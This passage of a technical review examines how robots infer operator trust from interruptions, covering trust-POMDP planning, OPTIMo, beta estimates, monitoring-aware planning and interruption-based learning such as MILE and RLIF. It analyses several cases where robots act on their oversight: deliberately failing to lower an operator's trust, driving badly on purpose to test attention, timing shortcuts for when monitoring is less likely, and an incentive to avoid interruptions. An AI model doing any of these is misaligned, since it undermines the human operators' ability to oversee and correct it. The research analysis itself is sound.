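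These figures almost match the case-based results of 1.6, 1.3, 1.8 and 1.6. Most of the improvement in the simulation could therefore come from jumping away from the failed behaviour, which the robot could do without remembering anything. A large store of cases should do slightly better than blind drawing. By the end of the trials, the robot usually needed only one suggestion from its cases after a failure, which would give a mean of about 1.4 with the speed-focused operator.

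Cases would matter more if acceptable behaviours were rare. If only one behaviour in 100 were acceptable, drawing at random would take about 100 attempts on average, while a good case could still lead the robot straight to an acceptable one. But the robot would have to build up those cases through the random walk, which Floyd and colleagues regard as the main limitation of their approach. This wasn't a large burden here, because the robot stored only 24 cases in 500 trials with the speed-focused operator, 18 with the safety-focused operator and 33 with the balanced one. Floyd and colleagues suggest supplying some cases in advance, or linking interruptions to particular settings, so that a stop close to an obstacle leads to a larger padding.

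Floyd and colleagues conclude from the trials with a randomly chosen operator that the robot can quickly tell its users apart, even with cases from all three in its memory. But the robot may not need to tell them apart to do well in these trials. The balanced operator reacts to lateness as readily as the speed-focused one and to collisions as readily as the safety-focused one, so it interrupts any given behaviour at least as often as either of them. Nearly half of all behaviours pass with the balanced operator, and these will pass at least as easily with the other two.

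A vehicle fixed at 6 metres per second with 1.2 metres of padding would probably satisfy all three operators without adapting. To test whether the robot can tell operators apart, the simulation would need operators with conflicting requirements, for example one who also interrupted any drive faster than 3 metres per second.

### Patrols, feedback and explanations

Later in 2014, the same group added the patrol task, in which the vehicle looks for threats. The preferences of its speed-focused and detection-focused operators are harder to reconcile, because a faster vehicle has less time to inspect each object. Cases again significantly reduced the number of behaviours the robot tried. The robot gathered a total of 25 cases from the two patrol operators, and *Incorporating Transparency During Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation* reused them two years later.

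In 2015 the group let the operator comment on the robot's performance. Such comments are often sporadic because teammates are busy, and different people word the same complaint differently. The robot therefore learned a model of the feedback from stored examples and used it to choose its next behaviour, which improved its adaptation in the simulation.

Even one word from the operator helps in the two-setting vehicle example. If the robot learns that the operator finds it too slow and raises its speed by one step after each rejection, it gets from 0.5 to 3.5 metres per second in six steps, whereas the random walk usually tries dozens of behaviours after a bad start. However, the operator's complaint doesn't always identify the setting that needs to change. At a padding of 0.9, the narrow gap slows the vehicle down whatever its speed setting, so the rule fails.

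The 2016 work also let the robot explain to the operator why it had changed its behaviour. The robot based these explanations on the operator's explicit feedback. For example, a robot that has just sped up can explain that it had been too slow. Floyd and Aha (2017) extended this work by drawing the explanations from information already stored in the robot's cases, so the robot didn't have to collect or learn anything more. In both versions, the explanations closely matched the scripted operator's assessment of the robot.

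This check is useful because an operator who hears the wrong reason can correct the robot before it makes another bad change. However, the conditions were favourable, because the feedback examples used in 2016 came from a version of the simulation in which the operator commented every time. Real teammates often don't, which was the problem the 2015 work started from. A match with scripted comments also doesn't show whether an explanation makes a person trust the robot more or interrupt it less.

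*Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* comes closer to that question with an experiment on people. It tested whether operators trusted an autonomous robot more after an explanation of what to expect from it. Besides surveying the operators, the experiment gave them a task of their own and measured how willing they were to work on it while the robot ran by itself. By this measure, explanations helped offset the effect of seeing a new robot in an unfamiliar place. The explanation covered the robot's normal behaviour, though, and an operator who has just stopped a robot five times may be harder to reassure.

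### Limits of a scripted operator

The group ran all of its evaluations between 2014 and 2017 in simulation, and in 2016 the researchers said they were still planning user studies. How well the results apply to real people therefore depends on how closely people behave like the scripted operator.

The simulated operator's preferences never change. Floyd and colleagues point out that an operator who usually wants speed would probably want care if the vehicle were carrying hazardous material, and that a cautious operator might want speed in an emergency. Each trial ends as soon as a behaviour passes, so the simulation never tests how the robot would respond if the operator's preferences changed.

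The script also doesn't model impatience. A person who has just stopped dozens of drives may be quicker to stop the next one, even if the driving has improved. Suppose that an operator would interrupt a behaviour on 30 per cent of drives if the robot tried it first, but on 55 per cent after a long series of bad drives. The chance that the behaviour reaches +5 before −5 then falls from 99 per cent to 27 per cent. The robot would reject good behaviours because of the bad drives before them, and if it stored those rejections in its cases, it could make worse choices in later trials too.

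Changes of goal, which the robot assumes are rare and the script leaves out, could do similar damage. The same behaviour leads to stops for bad driving on 30 per cent of drives. If new errands independently gave the operator a reason to stop 30 per cent of drives, the operator would interrupt 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 per cent of them, and the behaviour would pass only 45 per cent of the time. Floyd and colleagues propose that the robot should reason about the operator's current goals and match its behaviour to new ones, without concluding that its driving was untrustworthy. The next command would help the robot work out why it was stopped. An operator who stops the vehicle and sends it to the same place again was probably unhappy with the drive, while a new destination suggests an errand.

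A test with people would also have to separate the benefit of estimating the operator's preferences from the benefit of acting on them. University of Michigan (2024) describes experiments with a suitable comparison, although the robot only gives advice, which the person can only accept or reject. An aerial robot assesses the danger inside a building and recommends whether to send in a shield robot, which protects the person's health but takes time. One version of the aerial robot assumes that the person weighs health against time as it does, a second learns the person's priorities but keeps pursuing its own, and a third learns the person's priorities and adopts them. Participants rate their trust after each recommendation. A similar study could show whether adaptation itself makes people interrupt less if it included a version of Floyd and colleagues' vehicle that estimated trust but never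 changed its driving.

### Testing for over-trust

The 2014 method aims for acceptance rather than calibrated trust. If an operator wrongly believes that the robot can't manage a narrow street and keeps stopping it there, the robot will give up a good behaviour. It may also keep a dangerous behaviour if nobody is watching to interrupt it.

To remedy over-trust, Floyd and colleagues suggest that the robot continue to evaluate trust after accepting a behaviour, and occasionally perform an untrustworthy behaviour as a test. If the operator didn't interrupt, the robot could tell them that they were trusting it too much.

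Driving close to obstacles is a risky way to test whether the operator is watching, because it is safe only if somebody is ready to stop the vehicle. The robot could choose a harmless test such as driving slowly, but that would work only with an operator who minds delays. The safety-focused operator lets 95 per cent of late drives continue even when paying full attention, so the robot would have to do something that looks unsafe to learn whether this operator is watching.

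One test may not be enough, either. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator has stopped watching, and that an attentive operator would interrupt the test 95 per cent of the time. If nobody interrupts, the probability of inattention rises to 69 per cent by Bayes' rule, so a robot that accused the operator would be wrong nearly one time in three. A second unanswered test raises the probability to 98 per cent, but it requires the robot to drive badly on purpose again.

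The test also has a drawback when the operator is attentive. The operator sees the vehicle drive badly for no apparent reason, stops it, and may trust it less from then on. Unless the designer excludes test drives from the trust score, the robot will also count the stop against its normal behaviour, which the operator had no complaint about.

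## Planning theory: interruptions as evidence of hidden trust

The robots in the 2014 simulations counted interruptions but had no model of the operator who interrupted them. Planning theory provides a model in which the operator's hidden trust rises or falls with the robot's results and affects the chance of the next interruption. A robot with such a model can predict that finishing an easy task now will make the operator less likely to interrupt a harder one later.

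### The trust-POMDP

Chen and colleagues built a model of this kind, called the trust-POMDP, for their table-clearing robot. Its state has a visible part, x, which records the objects still on the table, and a hidden part, θ, which is the operator's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. At each step, the robot reaches for an object. The operator sees which one, then either stops the robot and moves the object by hand or lets the robot carry on.

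The operator's choice could depend on everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories grows with every step. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the history affects the choice only through the operator's trust. Two operators with the same trust then react alike, even if one has watched three successes and the other has just arrived.

After each step, trust changes according to

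θ′ ~ N(αₑθ + βₑ, σₑ²)

where θ is the trust before the step, θ′ is the trust after it, and e is the outcome, such as a successfully moved bottle, a dropped can or an interruption at the glass. N is a normal distribution with the mean and variance given in the brackets, and every outcome has its own α, β and σ. With the invented values α = 0.9 and β = 1 for a moved bottle, a trust of 3 rises to 3.7 on average and a trust of 6 rises to 6.4. Since the scale has only seven levels, Chen and colleagues convert the curve into seven probabilities that add up to one. In their fitted model, successes raised trust and failures lowered it, with failures doing more damage when trust was high. Interruptions left trust unchanged or slightly lower.

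The operator's decision depends on trust in two stages:

c = S(kⱼθ + mⱼ)

P(no interruption) = S(c × r₊ + (1 − c) × r₋)

Here c is the operator's confidence that the robot will succeed with object j, and r₊ and r₋ are the points for a success and a failure with that object. The numbers kⱼ and mⱼ, fitted separately for each object, convert trust into confidence. S is the logistic function S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. For the wine glass, which earns 3 points for a success and −9 for a failure, the expression in the second bracket is 12c − 9. An operator who is 90 per cent confident lets the robot continue 86 per cent of the time, while one who is 60 per cent confident does so 14 per cent of the time.

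For a bottle, which is worth 1 point or 0, the same expression is c, which lies between 0 and 1. The formula as written therefore implies that even a completely confident operator stops the robot at 27 per cent of bottles, but at only 5 per cent of glasses. This is hard to believe, since the participants generally let the robot take the bottles even when they trusted it little. The problem arises because the formula has no separate constant for how strongly people respond to a difference in points. For the same reason, counting the rewards in tenths of a point would change its predictions.

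The robot learns about trust from the operator's action a, which is either an interruption or none. If b(θ) is the old belief, Bayes' rule and the trust dynamics together give the new one:

b′(θ′) = Σ p(θ′ | θ, e) P(a | θ, j) b(θ) / Σ P(a | θ, j) b(θ)

Both sums run over the seven values of θ. The general update described earlier applied the change of state first. Here the operator acts on the trust they have before the outcome, so the robot first updates on the evidence and then accounts for the change in trust. The robot's chance of dropping the object doesn't depend on trust, so it cancels out.

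Finally, the planning objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, robot's actionₜ, operator's actionₜ)]

The sum runs over all steps t, and γ is the discount factor, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.99. The expectation covers the robot's uncertainty about trust and the operator's reactions. The policy chooses an object based on the belief and what is left on the table. Chen and colleagues computed the policy with SARSOP, an algorithm that can handle about 100,000 states, which corresponds to a table with roughly nine objects.

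The resulting robot moves the three bottles first, then the can, and finally the glass. A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass because it is worth the most. People interrupted the trust-aware robot less (see the section on experiments).

### Two items in either order

A smaller example with invented numbers shows where the advantage comes from. The robot has to move one fragile item and one safe item, and never drops either. The operator's trust is high with probability 0.4 and low with probability 0.6.

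| Item | Value | Chance of a stop, low trust | Chance of a stop, high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Safe | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the operator lets the robot finish an item, low trust becomes high trust half the time. If the operator interrupts, the robot gets no reward for the item and trust doesn't change. Future rewards are not discounted.

If the robot takes the safe item first, the calculation runs as follows:

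1. The operator lets the robot finish the safe item with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, which is worth 0.94 points on average.
2. If the robot finishes, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of low trust from 0.6 to 0.54 / 0.94 = 0.574.
3. The success then turns half of that into high trust, leaving 0.287 for low and 0.713 for high.
4. With this belief, the fragile item gets through with probability 0.287 × 0.3 + 0.713 × 0.9 = 0.728.
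5. If the operator stops the safe item, trust must be low, because an operator with high trust never does so. The fragile item then gets through with probability 0.3.
6. Overall, the fragile item gets through with probability 0.94 × 0.728 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.702, which is worth 2.11 points. The total is 3.05.

Taking the fragile item first gives a lower total:

1. The fragile item gets through with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is worth 1.62 points.
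2. If it does, the probability of low trust falls to 0.18 / 0.54 = 0.333, and the success halves that to 0.167. The safe item then gets through with probability 0.167 × 0.9 + 0.833 × 1 = 0.983.
3. If the operator stops it, the probability of low trust rises to 0.42 / 0.46 = 0.913. The safe item then gets through with probability 0.913 × 0.9 + 0.087 × 1 = 0.909.
4. Overall, the safe item gets through with probability 0.54 × 0.983 + 0.46 × 0.909 = 0.949, so the total is 2.57.

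The safe item gets through almost as often in either position, but the fragile item goes from 54 to 70 per cent when it comes second. This gain comes entirely from the assumption that success builds trust. If τ is the probability that a success turns low trust into high, the safe-first order scores 2.56 + 0.972τ and the fragile-first order scores 2.56 + 0.018τ. The safe item should go first whenever τ is positive, so a designer can choose the right order even with a poor estimate of τ. However, a robot that values points from the second item at less than about 59 per cent of their full value should take the fragile item first.

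The operator's behaviour contributes little to the belief. When the robot finishes the safe item, the probability of high trust rises from 0.40 to 0.71, but the lack of an interruption raises it only to 0.43. The rest of the rise comes from the designer's assumption about how a success affects trust. Safe items, like the slow drives in the earlier example, provide little evidence about trust.

The belief can't influence the robot's choice in this example, because only one item remains after the first. The robot could use the belief if it had another option, such as asking for assistance. If handing the fragile item to the operator earned 1 point, the robot should do so after a stop on the safe item, because trying the fragile item itself would earn only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points on average. But the operator stops the robot on the safe item only 6 per cent of the time, so this 0.1-point gain adds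 just 0.006 points on average.

The order reverses if the robot is bad at handling the fragile item. With a 10 per cent chance of success and a loss of 9 points for a breakage, each attempt the operator allows loses 7.8 points on average. The expected loss is 4.2 points if the fragile item comes first and 5.5 if it comes second, because by then the operator is less likely to step in. Chen and colleagues found the same reversal when they gave their robot a 90 per cent chance of failing with the glass: it took the glass first, while trust was still low enough for an interruption to be likely. When they also allowed it to fail deliberately, it sometimes did so to lower the operator's trust, a behaviour discussed in a later section.

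### OPTIMo

The trust-POMDP combines estimating trust with choosing actions, but a robot can also do the two separately. OPTIMo (the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, only estimates trust. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), Xu made it part of a larger system for robots whose operators occasionally take over to help.

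OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of the probabilistic links between variables over time. It divides the interaction into short windows, each with a hidden trust value. Trust in one window depends on trust in the previous window and on how well the robot has performed. Trust also affects what the operator does and reports, so the robot can infer trust from these observations.

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) describes OPTIMo as recording whether the robot succeeded and whether the operator intervened, each as 0 or 1. OPTIMo can also use the operator's report of whether trust has fallen, stayed the same or risen, and a direct rating of trust between 0 and 1. If the operator stops the robot but then reports unchanged trust, the stop probably had a cause other than lost trust, such as a new errand.

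Xu fits OPTIMo to each operator and reports more accurate predictions than several existing techniques, but the robot needs data from each new operator, including some trust reports. Because OPTIMo has no rewards or plans, Xu adds a separate rule that makes the robot behave more conservatively when its trust estimate falls. This rule is easier to compute than a full trust-POMDP policy. However, the robot reacts only after detecting a loss of trust, whereas the table-clearing robot plans the order of its tasks to prevent interruptions.

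### Running sums and beta estimates

Another group of models counts successes and failures using the beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The simplest version adds one to α for each success and one to β for each failure, and estimates trust as the mean, α / (α + β). *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses a model of this type, which updates at the end of each task.

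Unlike the trust score in the 2014 simulations, this estimate levels off as commands accumulate. Suppose the operator interrupts each command with probability q. The score gains 1 for each uninterrupted command and loses 1 for each interrupted one, so after n commands it averages n × (1 − 2q), which grows with n as long as q is below one half. Starting from α = β = 1, the mean of the beta estimate averages (1 + n(1 − q)) / (2 + n), which approaches 1 − q as n grows. The table uses q = 0.35, roughly the figure for the balanced operator on the fast route in the earlier example.

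| Commands | Average running sum | Beta estimate | Spread of the beta curve (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The running sum mixes how well the operator accepts the robot's behaviour with how long the robot has been running. A score of +30 could come from 30 commands with no interruptions or from 100 commands with 35 interruptions. This is not a problem in the 2014 simulations, because the robot stops counting at +5 or −5. If it kept evaluating trust after accepting a behaviour, as Floyd and colleagues suggest, the sum would be misleading.

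A beta estimate can also react too slowly. Suppose that after 100 commands at this rate, the operator begins to stop every drive. The running sum takes 35 stops to fall from +30 to −5, and the beta estimate takes 31 to fall below one half. An ageing factor solves this by multiplying both counts by a number below one before each new result. With a factor of 0.9, the counts add up to about 10 in the long run, and three stops in a row are enough to bring a typical estimate below one half. However, the estimate then keeps fluctuating around 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

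In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) update the trust estimate continually during a task. Their robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle to a target. At each of the 20 time steps, a reward function learned from human demonstrations scored the movement, and the score changed α or β depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. In five tests, the final estimate differed from the participant's own rating by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 for a model that updated only at the end of each task. The end-of-task model was more accurate in the first two tests, in which the robot succeeded.

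All of these ratings came from one participant with experience in the field, so they can't show how well the method works for other people. Dagdanov and colleagues argue that their estimates settle because old results fade, but the counts can only grow under their printed formula, which gives the most recent count full weight and adds a share of every earlier count to it.

A beta count tracks a success rate, so it needs an additional assumption before it measures trust. If the robot counts completed and interrupted tasks, moving three bottles without interruption raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, and moving three wine glasses would raise it by the same amount. The trust-POMDP treats bottles and glasses differently because it has a separate decision model for each object.

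### Operators who look away

The models described so far assume that the operator is always watching. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's model, the operator decides at the start of each task whether to monitor the robot, and trust determines how likely they are to do so. An operator who is monitoring stops an unexpected plan sooner if they trust the robot less or if the plan is stranger.

A plan can be unexpected without being wrong. In one demonstration, an astronaut on Mars supervises a rover that can carry soil, rock and metal samples at once. The astronaut doesn't know this and expects the rover to empty its store between samples. The rover can follow the longer plan that the astronaut expects or the shorter one that looks like a mistake. The model also allows a compromise between the two.

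Trust has a number of levels, and at level i the operator monitors with probability ω(i). An expected plan always raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. For an unexpected plan, the probabilities are

P(up one level) = 1 − ω(i)

P(no change) = ω(i) × F

P(down one level) = ω(i) × (1 − F)

where F is higher the closer the plan comes to the operator's expectations. At the top level, trust stays the same instead of rising. The first line means that an operator who wasn't watching gains trust on seeing that the robot has reached its goal. The expected cost of a plan is

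(1 − ω(i)) × cost of the whole plan + ω(i) × cost under monitoring

If the operator stops the robot, the cost under monitoring consists of the steps it has already taken plus a penalty for not finishing.

An invented example shows how the robot uses these formulas. The expected plan costs 30 and the short plan costs 10, but an operator who is watching always stops the short plan. The penalty for not finishing is 40, F is 0 for the short plan, and the operator monitors with probability 1, 0.74, 0.49 or 0.24 at the four trust levels. At the third level, an operator who is watching would stop the short plan after five steps that cost 1 each. The short plan's expected cost is therefore 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 45 = 27.2. This is less than 30, so a robot that considered only the current task would choose the short plan.

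But an operator who catches the short plan loses trust and will watch more often. At the top level, the operator would let the short plan run for eight steps before stopping it, so its expected cost there is only 0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × 48 = 19.1. Starting from the third level with a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost over all future tasks is about 219 if the robot uses the expected plan at the third level and the short plan at the top, and about 236 if it uses the short plan at both. The robot should therefore accept the extra 2.8 points to reach the top level sooner.

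The calculated policy for the rover has the same structure, with the expected plan at the three lower levels and the short plan at the top. Its expected cost from the lowest level was 179, compared with 416 for always using the expected plan. At the top level in the demonstration, the astronaut still monitors 24 per cent of tasks. If every monitored short plan ends in a stop, the rover will alternate between the top two levels. It will use the short plan on about 81 per cent of tasks and lose 19 per cent of all tasks to interruptions. The benefit of shorter plans outweighs these interruptions for this rover.

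Zahedi and Sreedharan also ran an experiment with 79 participants, mostly students. Over ten rounds, each participant could either monitor a simulated robot that moved around a map or earn extra points by labelling images. The participants' map differed from the robot's, so its most efficient route looked wrong to them. They rated their trust after every round. In this setup trust predicts interruptions, and the robot uses the ratings directly instead of inferring trust from interruptions.

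Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded participants who had monitored three rounds or fewer. Among the rest, final trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with a robot that chose between the plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always took the efficient route. Trust rose fastest with a robot that always followed the expected plan, but at an average total cost of 3,170, compared with 156.

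The size of that saving depends on the action costs the researchers chose for the expected routes, which were as high as 245 points for clearing or crossing rubble and 1 for an ordinary action. The t statistic they report for the difference, 9.63, is also too large for the means and standard deviations they give. With at most 18 people in the higher-cost group, t should be nearer 3, which would still be statistically significant. The larger value would fit a test that counted rounds instead of people.

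An operator who doesn't interrupt may trust the robot or may not be watching. In the table-clearing model, the lack of an interruption is evidence that the operator trusts the robot to handle that object, whereas in the monitoring model a completed short plan shows only that nobody was watching. The lack of monitoring is harmless as long as the robot's map is correct, which Zahedi and Sreedharan assume. They suggest that a robot that is unsure of its map should attach a large penalty to failing unobserved, so that it doesn't encourage complete trust.

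### Routes with a trust requirement

In these models, trust matters only because it affects points or costs. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* makes trust part of the goal. It states the goal in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". A designer can use this language to require a self-driving car to visit three intersections in a fixed order. The paper adds conditions on the belief about trust. For example, when the car reaches the last intersection, the probability that trust is 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale must be above one half.

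The planner combines the belief with a record of which parts of the goal the car has completed, then searches for the policy most likely to complete the whole goal. On each road, the car may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and the driver may take over. Since trust depends on how these encounters turn out, the planner may choose a longer route where the car has a better chance to build trust.

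In a driving simulator, 21 people rode both the planned routes and the shortest ones. The planned routes met the goal 85 per cent of the time and the shortest routes 77.5 per cent, a difference of about three drives. Average trust was 4.6 on the planned routes and 4.4 on the shortest.

Two details of the mathematics weaken the link to interruptions. After each road, the printed belief update averages over everything the car might have observed, so the new belief is the same whether or not the driver took over. The goal also requires that trust never become too low, but the formula counts trust as too low only if the probability of the lowest level exceeds one. No probability can exceed one, so every route satisfies the requirement.

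### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

The drivers' reactions also conflicted with simple trust dynamics. Their trust didn't necessarily rise after they watched the car handle the same incident well several times. Drivers whose trust had been low for a long time found it hard to regain, but a model that uses only the current level of trust can't account for how long it has been low.

Differences between people can produce the same pattern. In the two-item example, a success turns low trust into high trust half the time. Suppose this is an average over two equally common kinds of operator, one whose low trust always becomes high after a success and one whose trust never changes. After ten safe items without an interruption, the robot assigns a probability of almost 1 to high trust and predicts a 10 per cent chance of a stop on a fragile item. The true chance is 18 per cent, because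 some of the operators whose trust never changes still have low trust. Chen and colleagues fitted one model to all their participants and list this among its limitations.

The dynamics can also change over time. In Chen and colleagues' data from the physical robot, early successes raised trust more than later ones. When they fitted separate dynamics to the first two steps and the remaining three, the new plan had the robot take the can second instead of fourth. The data came from only 20 people, so the new dynamics are uncertain too, but the change shows that the order of tasks can depend on details that a small experiment can't settle.

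Chen and colleagues also simplify trust to a single value, though they acknowledge that people may trust some of a robot's functions more than others. In their decision model, the same trust can produce different confidence for bottles and glasses, but a success with either raises the one shared value. If moving a bottle convinced people only that the robot could move bottles, starting with bottles would have no benefit, and both orders in the two-item example would earn 2.56 points. If trust transferred partially, some of the benefit would remain, so the case for starting with easy tasks is strongest when the easy and hard tasks require similar skills.

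The assumption that interruptions depend only on trust and the object is the most serious problem for a robot that learns from them. In the example, the table gives zero probability to an operator with high trust stopping the safe item, so after one stop the robot assigns probability 1 to low trust. If a new errand ends one attempt in 20 regardless of trust, that probability should be only 0.81. Replacing the zero with a small positive probability would prevent this error, and a designer should do so even without knowing how often errands occur.

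It is also unclear how much including trust improves predictions of interruptions. Chen and colleagues compared their decision model with a version in which confidence in each object stays fixed. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the data more probable, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without. But the model with trust has at least three more parameters. Akaike's information criterion, a common correction for extra parameters, deducts one unit for each, which would cancel nearly all of the advantage if both figures come from the data used for fitting. The object the robot reached for may have influenced people's decisions more than their trust did.

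## Robot learning: interruptions as evidence of a bad action

Many researchers in robot learning treat an interruption as evidence about the action the robot was taking or about to take, and don't model trust. They use this evidence to improve the robot's policy, which is usually a neural network that turns camera images or sensor readings into movements several times a second.

The robot typically starts with a policy trained on human demonstrations, but this policy may be too weak to finish the task. Small errors lead the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors. An operator who takes over at such a moment shows the robot how to recover from a mistake it actually makes. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) argues that the moments when the operator chooses not to step in are also informative. Its method, Model-based Intervention Learning, includes a model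 of that choice.

### The operator's decision

The operator in MILE has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, because an arm can't announce every small movement and wait for approval. The decision depends on two things:

- What the operator expects the robot to do. π̂(a′ | s) is the probability the operator gives to action a′ in situation s.
- What the operator would do instead. Each action has a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking it. The operator picks action a with probability e^Q(s, a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions, so better actions are more likely but mistakes are possible.

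An operator who would take action a then interrupts with probability

P(interruption | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − Σ π̂(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) − c)

The sum is the average value of what the operator expects from the robot, and c is the effort of interrupting. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability (0.5 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2), so this is a probit model. Averaging over the actions the operator might prefer gives the overall probability of an interruption.

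Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections approaches a traffic cone. Steering round it has a value of 3, driving on has a value of 0, and c is 2, all of which are invented numbers. The operator believes the vehicle will drive on with probability 0.8.

1. The expected value of the vehicle's action is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.
2. The operator would steer with probability e³ / (e³ + 1) = 0.953.
3. An operator who would steer interrupts with probability Φ(3 − 0.6 − 2) = Φ(0.4) = 0.655.
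4. An operator who would drive on interrupts with probability Φ(0 − 0.6 − 2) = Φ(−2.6) = 0.005.
5. The overall probability is 0.953 × 0.655 + 0.047 × 0.005 = 0.62.

If the operator instead expected the vehicle to steer with probability 0.8, the probability of an interruption would fall to 0.08.

### What the robot can infer

The robot doesn't know these values. Suppose it can't tell whether the object ahead is a cone or an empty paper bag. If the object is a bag, driving on has a value of 3 and swerving a value of 0, and an operator who sees the bag and expects the vehicle to drive on interrupts with probability 0.08. If the two objects are initially equally likely, an interruption raises the probability that driving on is the worse action from 0.5 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.08) = 0.89. If the operator doesn't interrupt, the probability falls to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.92) = 0.29.

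Silence is weaker evidence when interrupting takes more effort, because an operator who has to walk across a room to reach the controls will let many poor actions pass. With c at 3, an interruption raises the probability that the action was bad to 0.97, but silence lowers it only to 0.43.

After taking over, the operator also demonstrates a better action. This helps when the robot is an arm that can move in countless directions, because a stop alone would rule out only one of them. The demonstration adds little when there are only two options, since ruling out one identifies the other.

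### Training two networks together

MILE uses one neural network for the robot's policy and another for the operator's expectations. During training, the policy also stands in for the operator's own choices, because the robot is meant to act as the operator would. MILE then doesn't need to know any values, because under the formula for the operator's choice, the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. In the example, ln 0.953 − ln 0.047 recovers the difference of 3. The two networks are therefore enough to calculate p, the predicted probability of an interruption.

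Training minimises the average of two penalties:

- The interruption penalty is −ln p at every step where the operator interrupted and −ln(1 − p) at every silent step. It adjusts both networks.
- The correction penalty is −ln π(a | s), where a is the action the operator took after interrupting and π is the robot's policy. It adjusts only the policy.

If the operator interrupts where the networks predicted a probability of 0.1, the first penalty is 2.3. Training can reduce it by changing which action the policy favours, or by changing the second network so that the operator appears to have expected something worse. The interruption alone does not show which change is right. The correction partly resolves this because it specifies what the policy should do in that situation, but silent steps come with no correction.

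The operator then supervises a few more attempts with the improved policy, and training starts again on all the data. The finished robot uses only the policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c and the spread of the normal distribution separately for each task, so the predicted probabilities partly reflect manual tuning.

### Other uses of the same data

Earlier methods used less of the recorded data. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, trained a driving policy to imitate what the operator did during takeovers and ignored everything else the vehicle did. They tested it on a real car that wove between simulated obstacles. The car had no collisions and never left the road, while a policy trained on demonstrations alone had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that the test included too little driving to support firm conclusions.

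Kelly and colleagues used the moment of takeover to set a warning threshold. Their policy consisted of several networks, and they recorded how much these disagreed whenever the operator took over. They set the threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started in situations below it.

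*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a method for robot arms that also learns from the robot's own actions. Sirius gives corrections half the total training weight and gives no weight to the 15 actions before each interruption. Liu and colleagues describe these weights as an approximation of the operator's trust, although the robot, unlike the planners in the previous section, keeps no estimate of trust. They report success rates 8 per cent higher than earlier methods in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real arms. Only one operator supervised each task.

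*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses interruptions as a reward signal. The action just before an interruption scores −1, every other action scores 0, and the robot uses reinforcement learning to maximise its total score. This suits tasks where people can recognise a mistake more easily than correct it. In a simulated walking task, a robot trained with a scripted operator that had about 20 per cent of the reference skill scored 103, where 100 is the reference. HG-DAgger scored only 12 because it copied the operator's poor walking.

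That result depended on well-judged interruptions. When the same operator interrupted at random, RLIF's score fell to 19. On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned within 20 minutes to insert a peg every time, and after seven rounds it could unfold a cloth 95 per cent of the time. This reward also gives a robot an incentive to avoid the interruption itself, which a later section examines.

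| Method | Operator's correction | Robot's actions just before | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates it | Ignores them | Ignores it |
| Sirius | Imitates it, with half the total weight | Discards the last 15 | Imitates the robot's own actions, with less weight |
| RLIF | Can add it to the data | Gives the last one −1 | Gives 0, the best possible score |
| MILE | Imitates it | Treats them as silence | Counts it as evidence that the expected action was acceptable |

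### How well MILE works

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a simulated lunar lander and three simulated arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. They compared it with the three methods above, with a network that imitated interruptions without modelling the decision to interrupt, and with an older method that gives corrections extra weight. The arm tasks used 15 supervised attempts each, and the other methods received the same number of interruptions as MILE. MILE had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in every task.

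The scripted operator in these simulations interrupted according to MILE's own probit model. The other methods also had to learn from this operator, whose decisions fit MILE's assumptions exactly, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. Over 20 rounds of one attempt each, the robot reached the scripted operator's skill within ten rounds on the drawer and peg tasks and then surpassed it.

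A test with a real robot arm and a human operator avoids this problem. The arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, with little room for error. Its initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not do this. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, MILE succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the other imitation methods improved little. The comparison did not include RLIF.

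Ten people aged 20 to 28 then supervised the same arm. They interrupted about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, and MILE predicted their interruptions better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a rule that always predicted no interruption. Most participants considered MILE's effectiveness and speed of improvement adequate. Each had watched the robot make three attempts beforehand, so their expectations were probably more accurate than those of an operator new to the robot.

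### Late reactions

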